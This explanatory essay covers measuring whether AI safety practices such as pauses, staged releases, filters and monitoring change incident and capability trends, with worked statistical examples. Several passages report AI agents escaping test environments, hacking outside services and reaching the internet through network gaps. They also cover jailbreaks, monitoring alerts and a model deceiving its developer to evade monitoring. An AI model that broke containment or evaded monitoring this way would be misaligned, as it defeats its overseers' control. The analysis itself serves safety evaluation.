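# Measuring whether gradual AI safety practices change capability or incident trends

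## What is being measured, and why a before-and-after comparison fails

Companies that build large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, introduce safety practices gradually. A safety practice is any measure that aims to reduce harm from AI. These practices cost money, delay products and restrict users, so it matters whether they reduce incidents or slow the growth of AI capabilities. This is difficult to measure, mainly because there is no record of what would have happened without them.

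Five kinds of practice come up most often. A staged release makes a model available first to a few users or with limited functions, and more widely later. The technology company G42, for instance, lists phased rollouts among its safeguards for models at the third of its four risk levels, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts. A pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. After such tests in 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A safety framework is a written policy that ties such findings to actions. The second version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model rated "High", and requires the company to halt further development of one rated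 "Critical" until specified protections are in place.

Usage filters and monitoring operate while people use the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes automated classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, and slower checks that review the stored logs later. A pause halts an activity temporarily, as when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after a serious accident. The categories overlap because a framework is largely a set of instructions for using the other four, so a study of a framework is a study of whichever of them it triggered.

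### Incidents and capability

Most of these practices aim to prevent incidents, events in which an AI system harms someone or nearly does. For example, a filter that blocks a request for malware succeeds if no harm follows.

Capability, the measured performance of models on tests of skill, has a looser connection to safety practices. A training pause slows its growth on purpose, and so would a halt under OpenAI's "Critical" rule. Other practices may slow it as a side effect. An audit takes staff and computing time away from the next model, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, cites research in which gains in safety came with losses in accuracy. A filter in front of a public chatbot should not change the underlying model's abilities. A flat stretch in a capability series can therefore be the goal of a practice, a side effect of it, or unrelated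 to it.

The two outcomes can also change at different times. If a company stops training its next model, its current models remain in use and can keep producing incidents at the old rate for months. The next quarter's incident count would therefore be a poor measure of the pause's effect.

### The counterfactual

The counterfactual is the course a series would have taken without the practice. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators have to estimate it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, do this by extending the earlier trend past the date of the intervention, as in their example of Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. The estimated effect is the difference between the extended trend and the observed data. AI undergoes a great deal of secular change, which *The use of segmented regression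 in analysing interrupted time series studies* defines as change that would have happened even without the intervention, and the extended trend has to include it.

That distance can take two basic shapes. For example, an invented capability score rises by one point a month until the developer stops training for three months after month 12. The score stays at 12 during the pause and then climbs by one point a month again, so it remains three points below its counterfactual. This is a level change, a one-off shift. (Strictly, the slope drops to zero for three months and a lasting level change follows, which is one of the patterns that Lopez Bernal and colleagues draw.) If there is no pause, but a new review step slows every later model, the score might rise by 0.8 points a month instead of one. The gap is then one point after five months, two after ten, and more than seven after three years.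 This is a slope change, which looks smaller than the effect of the pause at first but matters far more in the long run.

### What the averages show

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the average of a series before a practice began from its average afterwards. It can show a gain even when the practice lowered the average. For the invented score with the three-month pause, the mean is 6.5 over the first twelve months and 15.75 over the next twelve, so the pause appears to have raised the score by more than nine points. Without the pause the second mean would have been 18.5, so the pause lowered it by 2.75.

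Incident counts have the same problem. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), citing successive editions of the AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, holds 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The table considers a hypothetical practice that began on 1 January 2025. It compares three possible expectations for that year with the real count of 362 and with an invented count of 272, which assumes the practice prevented a quarter of those incidents.

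| What to expect for 2025 | Expected count | Real count (362) | Invented count (272) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of 2023 and 2024 | 191 | +90% | +42% |
| The same yearly increase as before (84 more) | 317 | +14% | −14% |
| The same yearly growth rate as before (56%) | 364 | −1% | −25% |

The last column is constructed so that the practice cuts incidents by 25%, but comparing the averages before and after shows a 42% rise. Growing use alone can cause this reversal. If use triples while the risk per request halves, incidents still rise by 50%. Extending the earlier trend gives a better estimate, but the result depends on which trend is chosen. A straight line shows only about half of the effect, while a constant growth rate shows all of it because 2025 happened to continue that rate, which nobody could have known from two earlier years.

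Published work contains similar cases. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monthly risk signal for deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. The signal measures how far recorded incidents exceed the number predicted from media attention and the availability of deepfake software. They compared its average before and after four waves of policy. The average rose by 1.00 standard deviations around a wave of early laws and platform bans, which they date to January 2020, and by 1.12 around a wave of standards in January 2022. Both rises were statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues interpret the result as consistent with an upward trend that was already under way, which is more sensible than concluding that banning deepfakes produced more of them.

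### Three obstacles

Italy's smoking ban took effect nationwide on one day, but few AI safety practices are introduced that way. It is hard to estimate credibly what would have happened without them because their dates are uncertain, other changes happen at the same time, and the metrics themselves change.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues require a clear division between the periods before and after an intervention, though a gradual introduction is acceptable if its beginning and end are known. A staged release has a different date for each stage. A safety framework has a publication date, but its effect depends on when and how thoroughly the company's staff follow it, which outsiders know little about. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that few external assessments of compliance exist, partly because there are no standardised audits.

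Even when the date of a change is certain, its effect can be impossible to isolate if something else changed at the same time. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended its testing within nine days. Abraham and colleagues analyze the death and the suspension as separate events, each with six months of data on either side. They estimate the same fall for both, 0.68 standard deviations, which is far from significant. The estimates match because both events fall in the same month of a monthly series, and no calculation on that series alone can divide the change between them. An AI developer creates the same problem if it adds a filter in the same month that it launches a new model.

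The result also depends on the measure used. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis, collisions in the reports that California requires by law fell from between six and eight a month to near zero. In the AI Incident Database, which depends heavily on news coverage, the same event appears as a small and statistically insignificant rise, because the suspension made news. A study that used only the database would have missed the clearest effect in the record. The database also keeps updating its figures for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

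### The evidence so far

Most existing work is descriptive. The AI Index tracks how many incidents the databases hold each year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) divides signs of trouble, such as OpenAI's content moderation actions, by measures of use, such as daily ChatGPT messages. It finds that this ratio is declining, which would be consistent with improving safety per unit of use, but cautions that the absolute level of risk is still an open question. Neither source tries to estimate the effect of a particular practice.

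Projections are easy to mistake for evidence. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) took monthly counts from the OECD's incident monitor for January 2018 to October 2024. The counts rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023, and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They then projected three paths to 2030 using exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that gives recent observations the most weight. With unchecked adoption, incidents could pass 2,500 a month. With moderate growth that regulation slows but does not contain, they reach about 1,000 a month. Under strong oversight, they decline after 2025 and may end below the level at which the projection began.

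The gap between the highest and lowest paths is an assumption about what oversight achieves, not an estimate of it. The forecast is based on past incident counts, which don't show how incidents respond to strong or weak supervision, so citing the chart as evidence that oversight works would be circular. The same paper also simulates a supervisor with a backlog of risk reports. That simulation assumes the effect too, because its rules make a kind of risk less frequent each time the supervisor handles a report of it.

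The forecast is hard to check against later data because the earlier and later figures must have been counted differently. Stanford HAI gives the OECD monitor's monthly peak as 435, in January 2026, but the earlier series had already reached 844 in early 2024. The later peak is about half the earlier one, but because the counting differs, this is not evidence that the strong-oversight path came true.

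Simulations make similar assumptions about capability. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) multiplies a developer's research efficiency by 0.85 for three rounds when a regulator commissions an audit, and by 0.95 when a regulator demands a safety disclosure. Such a model can show what would follow if audits slowed research by 15%, but testing whether they do requires data from real developers.

Cebrian and colleagues come closer to estimating an effect in a shorter passage on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They use more than 1,400 jailbreaks collected from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. To estimate what would have happened if OpenAI had not updated ChatGPT in June 2023 to make jailbreaking harder, they extend the rising trend from before the update. They then compare this estimate with the decline that followed. The comparison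 uses a single series with about half a year of data on each side of the update, so it cannot separate the update's effect from that of other changes, such as jailbreakers moving to places where nobody was collecting their prompts.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an interrupted time-series or synthetic-control study, the two standard designs for estimating a policy's effect without an experiment, of a leading AI developer's safety practice. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that it is too early to assess in detail how new transparency and incident-reporting laws affect actual risk. In response to the shortage of evidence, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends policies that generate evidence as they operate, such as systems for reporting harmful events after release.

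That leaves the tests by Abraham and colleagues as the largest set of effect estimates, and these are before-and-after comparisons. Abraham and colleagues tested 17 events in the history of self-driving cars and found no significant change after correcting for the number of tests. Of the eight events they expected to reduce risk, three were followed by a fall, four by a rise, and one by no change. Among 22 events in deepfake policy, the most striking success was TikTok's policy update of August 2020, after which the risk signal fell by 1.78 standard deviations. They conclude that rules work when a platform can enforce them.

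The idea is plausible, but the estimate gives it little support. The same method shows a rise of almost the same size after Facebook launched a contest for deepfake-detection software in December 2019. The TikTok update also falls near the start of a 15-month low that Abraham and colleagues themselves label "COVID-era suppression". In those years the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so each three-month window in the comparison would have averaged less than one incident.

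## Stating the expected effect and dating the practice

Abraham and colleagues expected eight of their self-driving events to reduce risk, but risk could easily fall by chance. Before looking at the data, an evaluator should therefore write down not only the expected direction but also which series the practice should affect, how long the effect should take to appear, and what shape it should have.

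Suppose a practice has no effect, and an evaluator without a dated note of predictions tests every combination of two series, three delays and four shapes, accepting any result that chance would produce one time in twenty. If the 24 tests were independent, at least one would succeed by luck 71% of the time. The tests overlap because they all use the same months, so the true figure is lower, but probably still far above the 5% that the evaluator would claim. A dated note removes most of this problem, provided it states which results would count against the practice.

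### The shape of an effect

The expected effect of most safety practices takes one of four shapes. The table shows each shape for a practice that begins in month 3, using an invented count that would otherwise have stayed at 100 a month.

| Month | Step | Ramp | Temporary dip | Dip with catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
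| 5 | 80 | 85 | 100 | 120 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| 7 and 8 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Average, months 3 to 8 | 80 | 85 | 93 | 100 |

A step takes full effect at once, while a ramp reaches the same level gradually. A temporary dip ends when the practice ends. In a dip with catch-up, the practice only postpones events, which are later added to the usual number, as when a developer releases several delayed models close together. A six-month average would not show this last effect at all, even though the practice changed the count in four of the six months.

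Catch-up looks different in a series that records the best result so far, such as the top benchmark score. The developer in the earlier example, whose three-month pause left it three points behind, could close the gap in six months by gaining 1.5 points a month instead of one. Its score would return to the counterfactual level without rising above it.

### Predictions for a filter, a staged release and a pause

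For example, a filter that blocks malware requests to a model should lower the number of malware incidents traced to that model, preferably counted per million requests because use keeps growing. The effect will take time to appear, since an attacker has to deploy the malware and a victim has to notice and report it. If the developer switches the filter on for everyone at once, the incident rate should drop in a single step, though the effect may fade as users learn to get around the filter. The trend in deepfake incidents should not change, and if those incidents fall too, something other than the filter is probably contributing to the decline. The number of blocked requests will jump on the first day, but that measures the filter's activity and is weak evidence of any change in harm.

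The note should also predict a size, which is harder than it looks. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reported how often its models refuse forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks when testers use jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that September, refused 91.5%, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of 79%. (Most of this comes from training the model to refuse, but the arithmetic is the same for a separate filter.)

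Real attackers can try again, though. If each makes ten attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of success, the share who succeed at least once falls from over 99% to 59%, a drop of only 41%. Nobody knows how persistent real attackers are, so the prediction should be a range. In the same document, OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. The number of complaints about blocked tasks should therefore rise.

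A staged release lowers early incident counts because fewer people are using the model. Suppose a model would cause 100 incidents a month with everyone using it, and the developer first gives access to 5% of users. If those users are typical, there will be five incidents in the first month. If the developer learns nothing from them, the dip is temporary, and the count rises to 100 a month once everyone has access. If the first users expose a defect that causes a fifth of the incidents, and the developer fixes it before widening access, the count rises only to 80. The prediction worth testing compares the monthly count after full release with that of a similar model released all at once.

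Early users are seldom typical. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Organisations that a developer has selected probably misuse a model less than the public does, and may report its faults more diligently. OpenAI also staged access by function, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Cyber incidents and other incidents therefore need separate predictions.

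The expected effect of a training pause depends on what stops. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 applied only to reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for better attempts, and only to the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company had not paused all research, training or customer products. Incidents among the public should therefore continue as before, while incidents inside OpenAI's own test systems should dip and then return when training resumes. Any effect on capability should appear only when the next model comes out, as a gap that lasts or closes depending on what researchers did in the meantime. A two-week gap may be too small to detect.

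Repairs that a company makes during a pause need their own prediction because they remain in place after the pause ends. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. That overhead continues after training resumes. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements slow the pace of model releases. This amounts to predicting a change in slope without giving its size. A specific number, such as four extra weeks between major models, would make the prediction testable.

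OpenAI did make one precise prediction. Its safety argument for a September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. On 20 September, an agent in that run reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). That one event disproved the prediction, although it is not enough to estimate how often such events happen.

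### One practice, several dates

A practice can have five dates: when someone announces it, when it begins, when it covers most of the relevant activity, when someone enforces it, and when it ends. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models has at least four. The company first required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of Sol or above, and on 7 August 2026 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It announced the expanded system on 18 August, when parts of it were already running. By 18 November, OpenAI described monitoring across most internal and external settings.

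Enforcement is a further step, because an alert has no effect until someone acts on it. Under the August rules, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Coverage and enforcement matter most for a study of harm, while a study of public trust might reasonably start from the announcement.

An intervention log is a dated record of each practice and its expected effect. The one below covers eight practices from 2026. A date range in a cell runs from the earliest to the latest day that fits the companies' statements and press reports.

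| Practice | Announced | Begun | What it covered | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | February | 24 February | The company's safety framework | Open-ended |
| OpenAI: two-week training pause | 18 August | 20 July to 4 August | RL training of the latest models intended for release | 3 to 18 August |
| OpenAI: hold on its largest planned RL run | 18 August | 20 July to 18 August | One run, while smaller ones continued | 28 August |
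| OpenAI: extra restrictions on Astra | By 10 August | 7 August | Work with Astra, which had to move to more secure systems | Open-ended |
| Anthropic: pause of higher-risk training environments | 31 August | Before 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments | Unknown, after several weeks |
| OpenAI: staged release of GPT-6 Astra | 1 September | 3 September | Daybreak organisations, then paying ChatGPT users and outside developers | Wide access after 3 September, day unknown |
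| OpenAI: September pause | By 26 September | 20 to 26 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 1 October |
| OpenAI: safety documentation for training runs | 28 September | 28 September to 18 November | Frontier RL runs | Open-ended |

OpenAI's two-week training pause shows that an announcement date can mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, in the past tense, and gave no start or end date. The earliest plausible start is 20 July, when the company temporarily shut down a software service that its training depends on, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Counting two weeks forward from 20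 July and two weeks back from 18 August gives the ranges in the table. An evaluator who took 18 August as the start would put the entire pause in the "before" period.

The end date depends on what counts as the pause. The two weeks were over by 18 August, but the largest planned run did not restart until 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Each of these pauses should have its own row because they covered different amounts of work.

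The start date of OpenAI's September pause is unclear because the company stopped work in two steps. After the incident on 20 September, it stopped the affected run and only "subsequently" decided to pause other work with its most capable models, in the words Prokerala quotes. The wider pause was public by 26 September, when Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) was published. Training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI described as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at 20 September, so the company seems to have counted from the first stopped run. The wider pause may have begun as late as 26 September and lasted only five days.

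OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone compiling a log in mid-October would have listed the pause as still in force. It helps to record when each entry was last confirmed and to leave an end date blank until there is evidence for it.

The date on which most customers gained access to Astra is missing. Axios reported on 3 September that ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers would get the model "in the coming days", which is precise enough for a quarterly incident series but not for a daily one. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but by early December the newsletter thezvi was discussing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. If the newer model contains the improvements meant for the withheld one, a capability series dated by public release would show a dip with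 catch-up, meaning a longer wait followed by a larger jump.

Anthropic's two entries are hard to date for different reasons. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, the company disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, which gives a rough duration but no usable start date. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came into force on a known day, but its effect is much harder to date. That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Dropping the pledge changes nothing until a situation arises in which the old policy would have required a pause. Because the change loosens a constraint, any effect should be to increase capability growth.

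The last row is a practice that OpenAI described before putting it fully in place. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify this. On 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) among the processes it had introduced. The practice therefore started sometime in those seven weeks, possibly at different times for different training runs.

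### Anticipation

Anticipation means people change their behaviour before a practice officially starts. OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August, on preliminary evidence, and by 10 August it had said it was pausing parts of the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It formally rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September. A study that dated the practice from the formal rating would count more than three weeks of restricted work as normal.

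Early compliance can hide an effect completely. Suppose a regulator announces a rule in month 10 that takes effect in month 13, and developers begin to comply early. Monthly incidents fall from a steady 100 to 95, 90 and 85 in months 10 to 12, and to 80 in month 13. An evaluator who extended a straight line through months 10 to 12 would predict 80 for month 13 and find no effect, even though the rule had cut incidents by a fifth. Ending the "before" period at month 9 avoids this error. If the announcement leaked, the period has to end earlier.

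Anticipation can also make a rule appear to have an effect when it has none. If developers who normally release four models a month rush to release six in the month before a rule begins and then release two in the month after, releases appear to fall by two-thirds, although the two-month total is unchanged.

People can respond to a practice only once they know about it. OpenAI's staff could respond to the summer pause from its first day, but the public could not respond until it was announced on 18 August. Early changes inside the company were effects of the pause, but a change in public behaviour before the announcement needs another explanation.

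### Replacing on and off with a dose

An on/off variable is zero before a practice starts and one afterwards, so it treats a small trial the same as full coverage. A dose variable measures how much of the practice was in force. In the example below, a filter prevents half of the incidents in the traffic it covers, and the developer extends it in stages. Without the filter, the incident count would have stayed at 100.

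| Month | Traffic covered | On/off variable | Dose | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 95 |
| 3 | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 50 |

With the on/off variable, incidents average 75 after the start, so the filter appears to prevent a quarter of incidents. Using the dose instead recovers the true effect, because the counts lie exactly on the line *incidents = 100 − 50 × dose*. Full coverage prevents 50 incidents, and covering each additional tenth of the traffic prevents five.

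Changes rarely fall on the first of the month, so a month's dose is the average of its daily coverage. If coverage rises from 10% to 40% after ten days of a 30-day month, the dose is 0.3. The same calculation turns an uncertain date into a range of doses. OpenAI's September pause filled between 5 and 11 of the month's 30 days, so the September dose for the paused work lies between 0.17 and 0.37. The range is wider for the two-week pause, which may have taken up 39% of July and 6% of August, or none of July and 45% of August. An evaluator with monthly data should run the analysis at both extremes and treat a result that appears at only one of them as unproven.

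The straight line in the filter example is also accurate only if every tenth of the traffic carries the same risk. If the developer starts with cautious business customers, the early stages will prevent few incidents. Incidents may also barely fall until coverage is complete if attackers can move to uncovered traffic.

Computing power also shifts between models, and OpenAI has published a rare measurement of this. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the processors allocated to RL work with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using roughly a quarter of the total allocation, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to models that the restrictions did not cover.

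The starting point was unusual as well, since RL computing had already dropped sharply after 20 July and most of the Astra-class runs between then and 6 August were tests of new safeguards. The 59% cut is therefore measured against an already disrupted period. It is still a sensible measure of the change for a study of incidents involving Astra. The 2% is a better measure for a study of how fast OpenAI's models improve overall, though even that figure assumes that computing power is as valuable when spent on an older model as on the newest one.

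## Turning incident reports into a usable series

An intervention log and a dose variable describe the practice. Testing whether the practice reduced harm also requires an incident series, which is the number or rate of reported harms in each period. The series depends on how much harm occurs per use, how much people use AI, and how likely an incident is to be recorded. All three can change while a developer introduces a practice.

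### How an incident reaches a database

A harmful event enters a public database only after passing six stages. Someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to an AI system, write it down and disclose it to outsiders. The database's editors or software then have to find the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The table shows how 1,000 invented events move through these stages.

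| Stage | Share that passes | Events left | A change that would raise the count while harm stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40% | 400 | A developer installs better monitoring |
| Attribution to AI | 75% | 300 | Investigators start asking whether a victim used a chatbot |
| Recording | 80% | 240 | Staff log every victim separately instead of every fault |
| Disclosure | 25% | 60 | A law requires companies to publish incidents |
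| Capture by a database | 50% | 30 | Editors begin to follow news in more languages |
| Fit with its scope | 80% | 24 | The database starts to accept near misses |

The shares multiply, so if the share of incidents that companies disclose doubles to 50%, the database shows 48 incidents instead of 24. If every share rises by only a tenth, the count rises by 77%.

Many safety practices improve detection, so harm can fall without lowering the incident count. If new monitoring prevents a quarter of all harmful incidents but raises the share that someone notices from 30% to 40%, the count stays the same.

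Public databases mostly contain incidents that outsiders found. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used automated text analysis to examine 480 cases from the AI Incident Database. Internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest. Companies probably catch a much larger share, since problems they find and fix themselves seldom become public. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, leaving more than 60% to automated monitors. If a developer starts catching more faults before outsiders do, the public count will fall whether the developer prevented the harm or only kept it quiet.

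The unit of recording can matter even more. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some entries describe many conversations, so the paper's estimate of total conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Of the twelve entries for 2025, six concern individual people, three report safety tests, and three are composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The increase is therefore threefold if one counts entries about individual people, sixfold if one counts all entries, and more than 5,000-fold if one counts estimated conversations.

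### What the main sources count

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has caused harm, but its monitor also tracks hazards, or potential dangers. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they were sudden and became public. The table compares these with other sources an evaluator might use.

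| Source | What it counts | Where reports come from | Main problem for measuring a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | News and public submissions | Depends on media attention |
| OECD monitor | Harms and hazards | News | Depends on media attention |
| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden public events with actual or potential harm | Includes public submissions | Misses slow or hidden harms |
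| California collision reports | Collisions of automated test vehicles | Mandatory company reports | Covers one technology in one state |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes involving vehicle automation | Mandatory company reports | The reporting rules have changed |
| AI company disclosures | Account bans and moderation actions, for example | Mostly the companies' own publications | Depends on enforcement |
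| Lawsuits | Harms that a claimant alleges | Court filings | Depends on the legal climate |

Among incident sources, company disclosures are the closest to a developer's own safety practices, but they often count misuse that the company stopped. If a developer doubles the share of abusive accounts it catches, bans double even though abuse has not increased. The published series are also short. The Anthropic figures in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include no account-ban data for 2023, and the report estimates part of 2024 from later data.

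New laws will produce more mandatory reports. The EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These duties start on different dates for different kinds of system. California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It covers some events that have not hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition of an incident.

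Little of this information will reach the public directly. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU law does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting. Outsiders may therefore see mainly indirect effects of these laws, as companies look harder for incidents and some cases reach the press. The intervention log should include the start date of each reporting duty, because a duty can raise public incident counts while harm stays the same.

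### When a reporting rule changes

The US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles shows how a rule change can create a false break in a series. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, first issued the order in 2021. It covers automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced the previous version on 16 June 2025. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the new version significantly eases some of the obligations.

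A notice in the Federal Register lists the main changes. Companies now have to report less severe crashes involving automated driving systems only if the property damage is above a threshold. If several companies are involved in one crash, they no longer all have to report it unless they have different information. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report confirming that they had no crashes, so it is harder to tell a month without crashes from a missing report.

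For example, suppose companies filed 100 reports a month before the change, of which 30 concerned minor crashes below the new threshold and 10 were duplicates. Without those 40, the monthly total falls to 60 even if crashes continue at the same rate. An evaluator studying a safety practice that began in the summer of 2025 could easily credit the practice with a 40% reduction.

NHTSA also changed which crashes it includes in its published charts. It used to include crashes of vehicles equipped with an automated driving system, but now selects those in which the system was engaged just before the crash. A crash could therefore drop out of the chart if a human was driving the equipped vehicle. Some companies had also labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the records, which moves each corrected crash from one series to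 another.

The best repair is to apply the new rules to the earlier months by removing duplicates and minor crashes. This works only if the old reports describe the damage in enough detail. Otherwise the evaluator can restrict the series to crashes that both versions of the rules cover, such as those in which someone died or went to hospital, but this leaves far fewer events. A third option is to include a one-off shift on 16 June 2025 in the statistical model. This removes the false break, but also the effect of any safety practice that began at the same time.

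Some rule changes cause no break in the series. The order's second amendment took effect on 15 May 2023, but parts of it only formalised what NHTSA already required in practice, according to Ballard Spahr (2023), another law firm. Other changes may affect reporting before they take effect. The Department of Transportation dates the third amendment to 24 April 2025, more than seven weeks before it took effect. Another break may follow. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, the order was due to expire in April 2026 and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule.

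### Event dates and late reports

Once the definition is consistent, the evaluator should count each incident once, in the month when it happened. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 self-driving incidents that had generated 565 media reports, an average of about 7.5 each. They found a declining trend when they counted by date of report, but a rising one when they counted by date of incident, with the expected number growing by about 44% every 37 months.

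An incident can also have several dates. The European Commission's reporting template has fields for when it started, when it ended and when someone detected it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the template does not define "end date", so it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The start date is usually the right one for testing a filter, because the filter could not have prevented an incident that was already under way.

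Recent months nearly always look safer than they were because some reports have yet to arrive. For deepfake incidents since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and a mean of 17, with 97.7% of incidents appearing within four months. For self-driving vehicles, the mean delay was 170 days. The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides the number of incidents reported so far by the share that normally arrives by that point. If a fifth of incidents normally arrive within the first month, three reports give an estimate of 15 incidents. One more report would raise the estimate to 20, so waiting a few months is often better than relying on the correction.

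Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays stay the same, but new reporting rules can change them. Suppose a new law raises the share of incidents reported in the first month from a fifth to a half. Ten incidents then produce five early reports, and the old correction, which multiplies early reports by five, gives an estimate of 25. The US crash reporting order instead extended its one-day deadline to five calendar days, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, and reports of less severe crashes are now due monthly. With fewer early reports, the old correction would underestimate the number of incidents.

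### Dividing by exposure

Exposure is the amount of use that could lead to incidents, such as miles driven or requests served. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Abraham and colleagues had data showing that automated vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The AI Incident Database contains 39 vehicle incidents for that period, or 1.67 per million miles.

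The number of incidents was roughly flat over that period, while the rate per mile fell slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than greater danger. But the evidence for a decline is weak, because chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

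Most AI systems have no equivalent of mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given eight deepfake programs, with less weight on older stars. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period they identified. Adjusted for stars, the risk was close to its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown. Stars measure how many people were interested in the software, which is a poor guide to how many fakes they made. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal.

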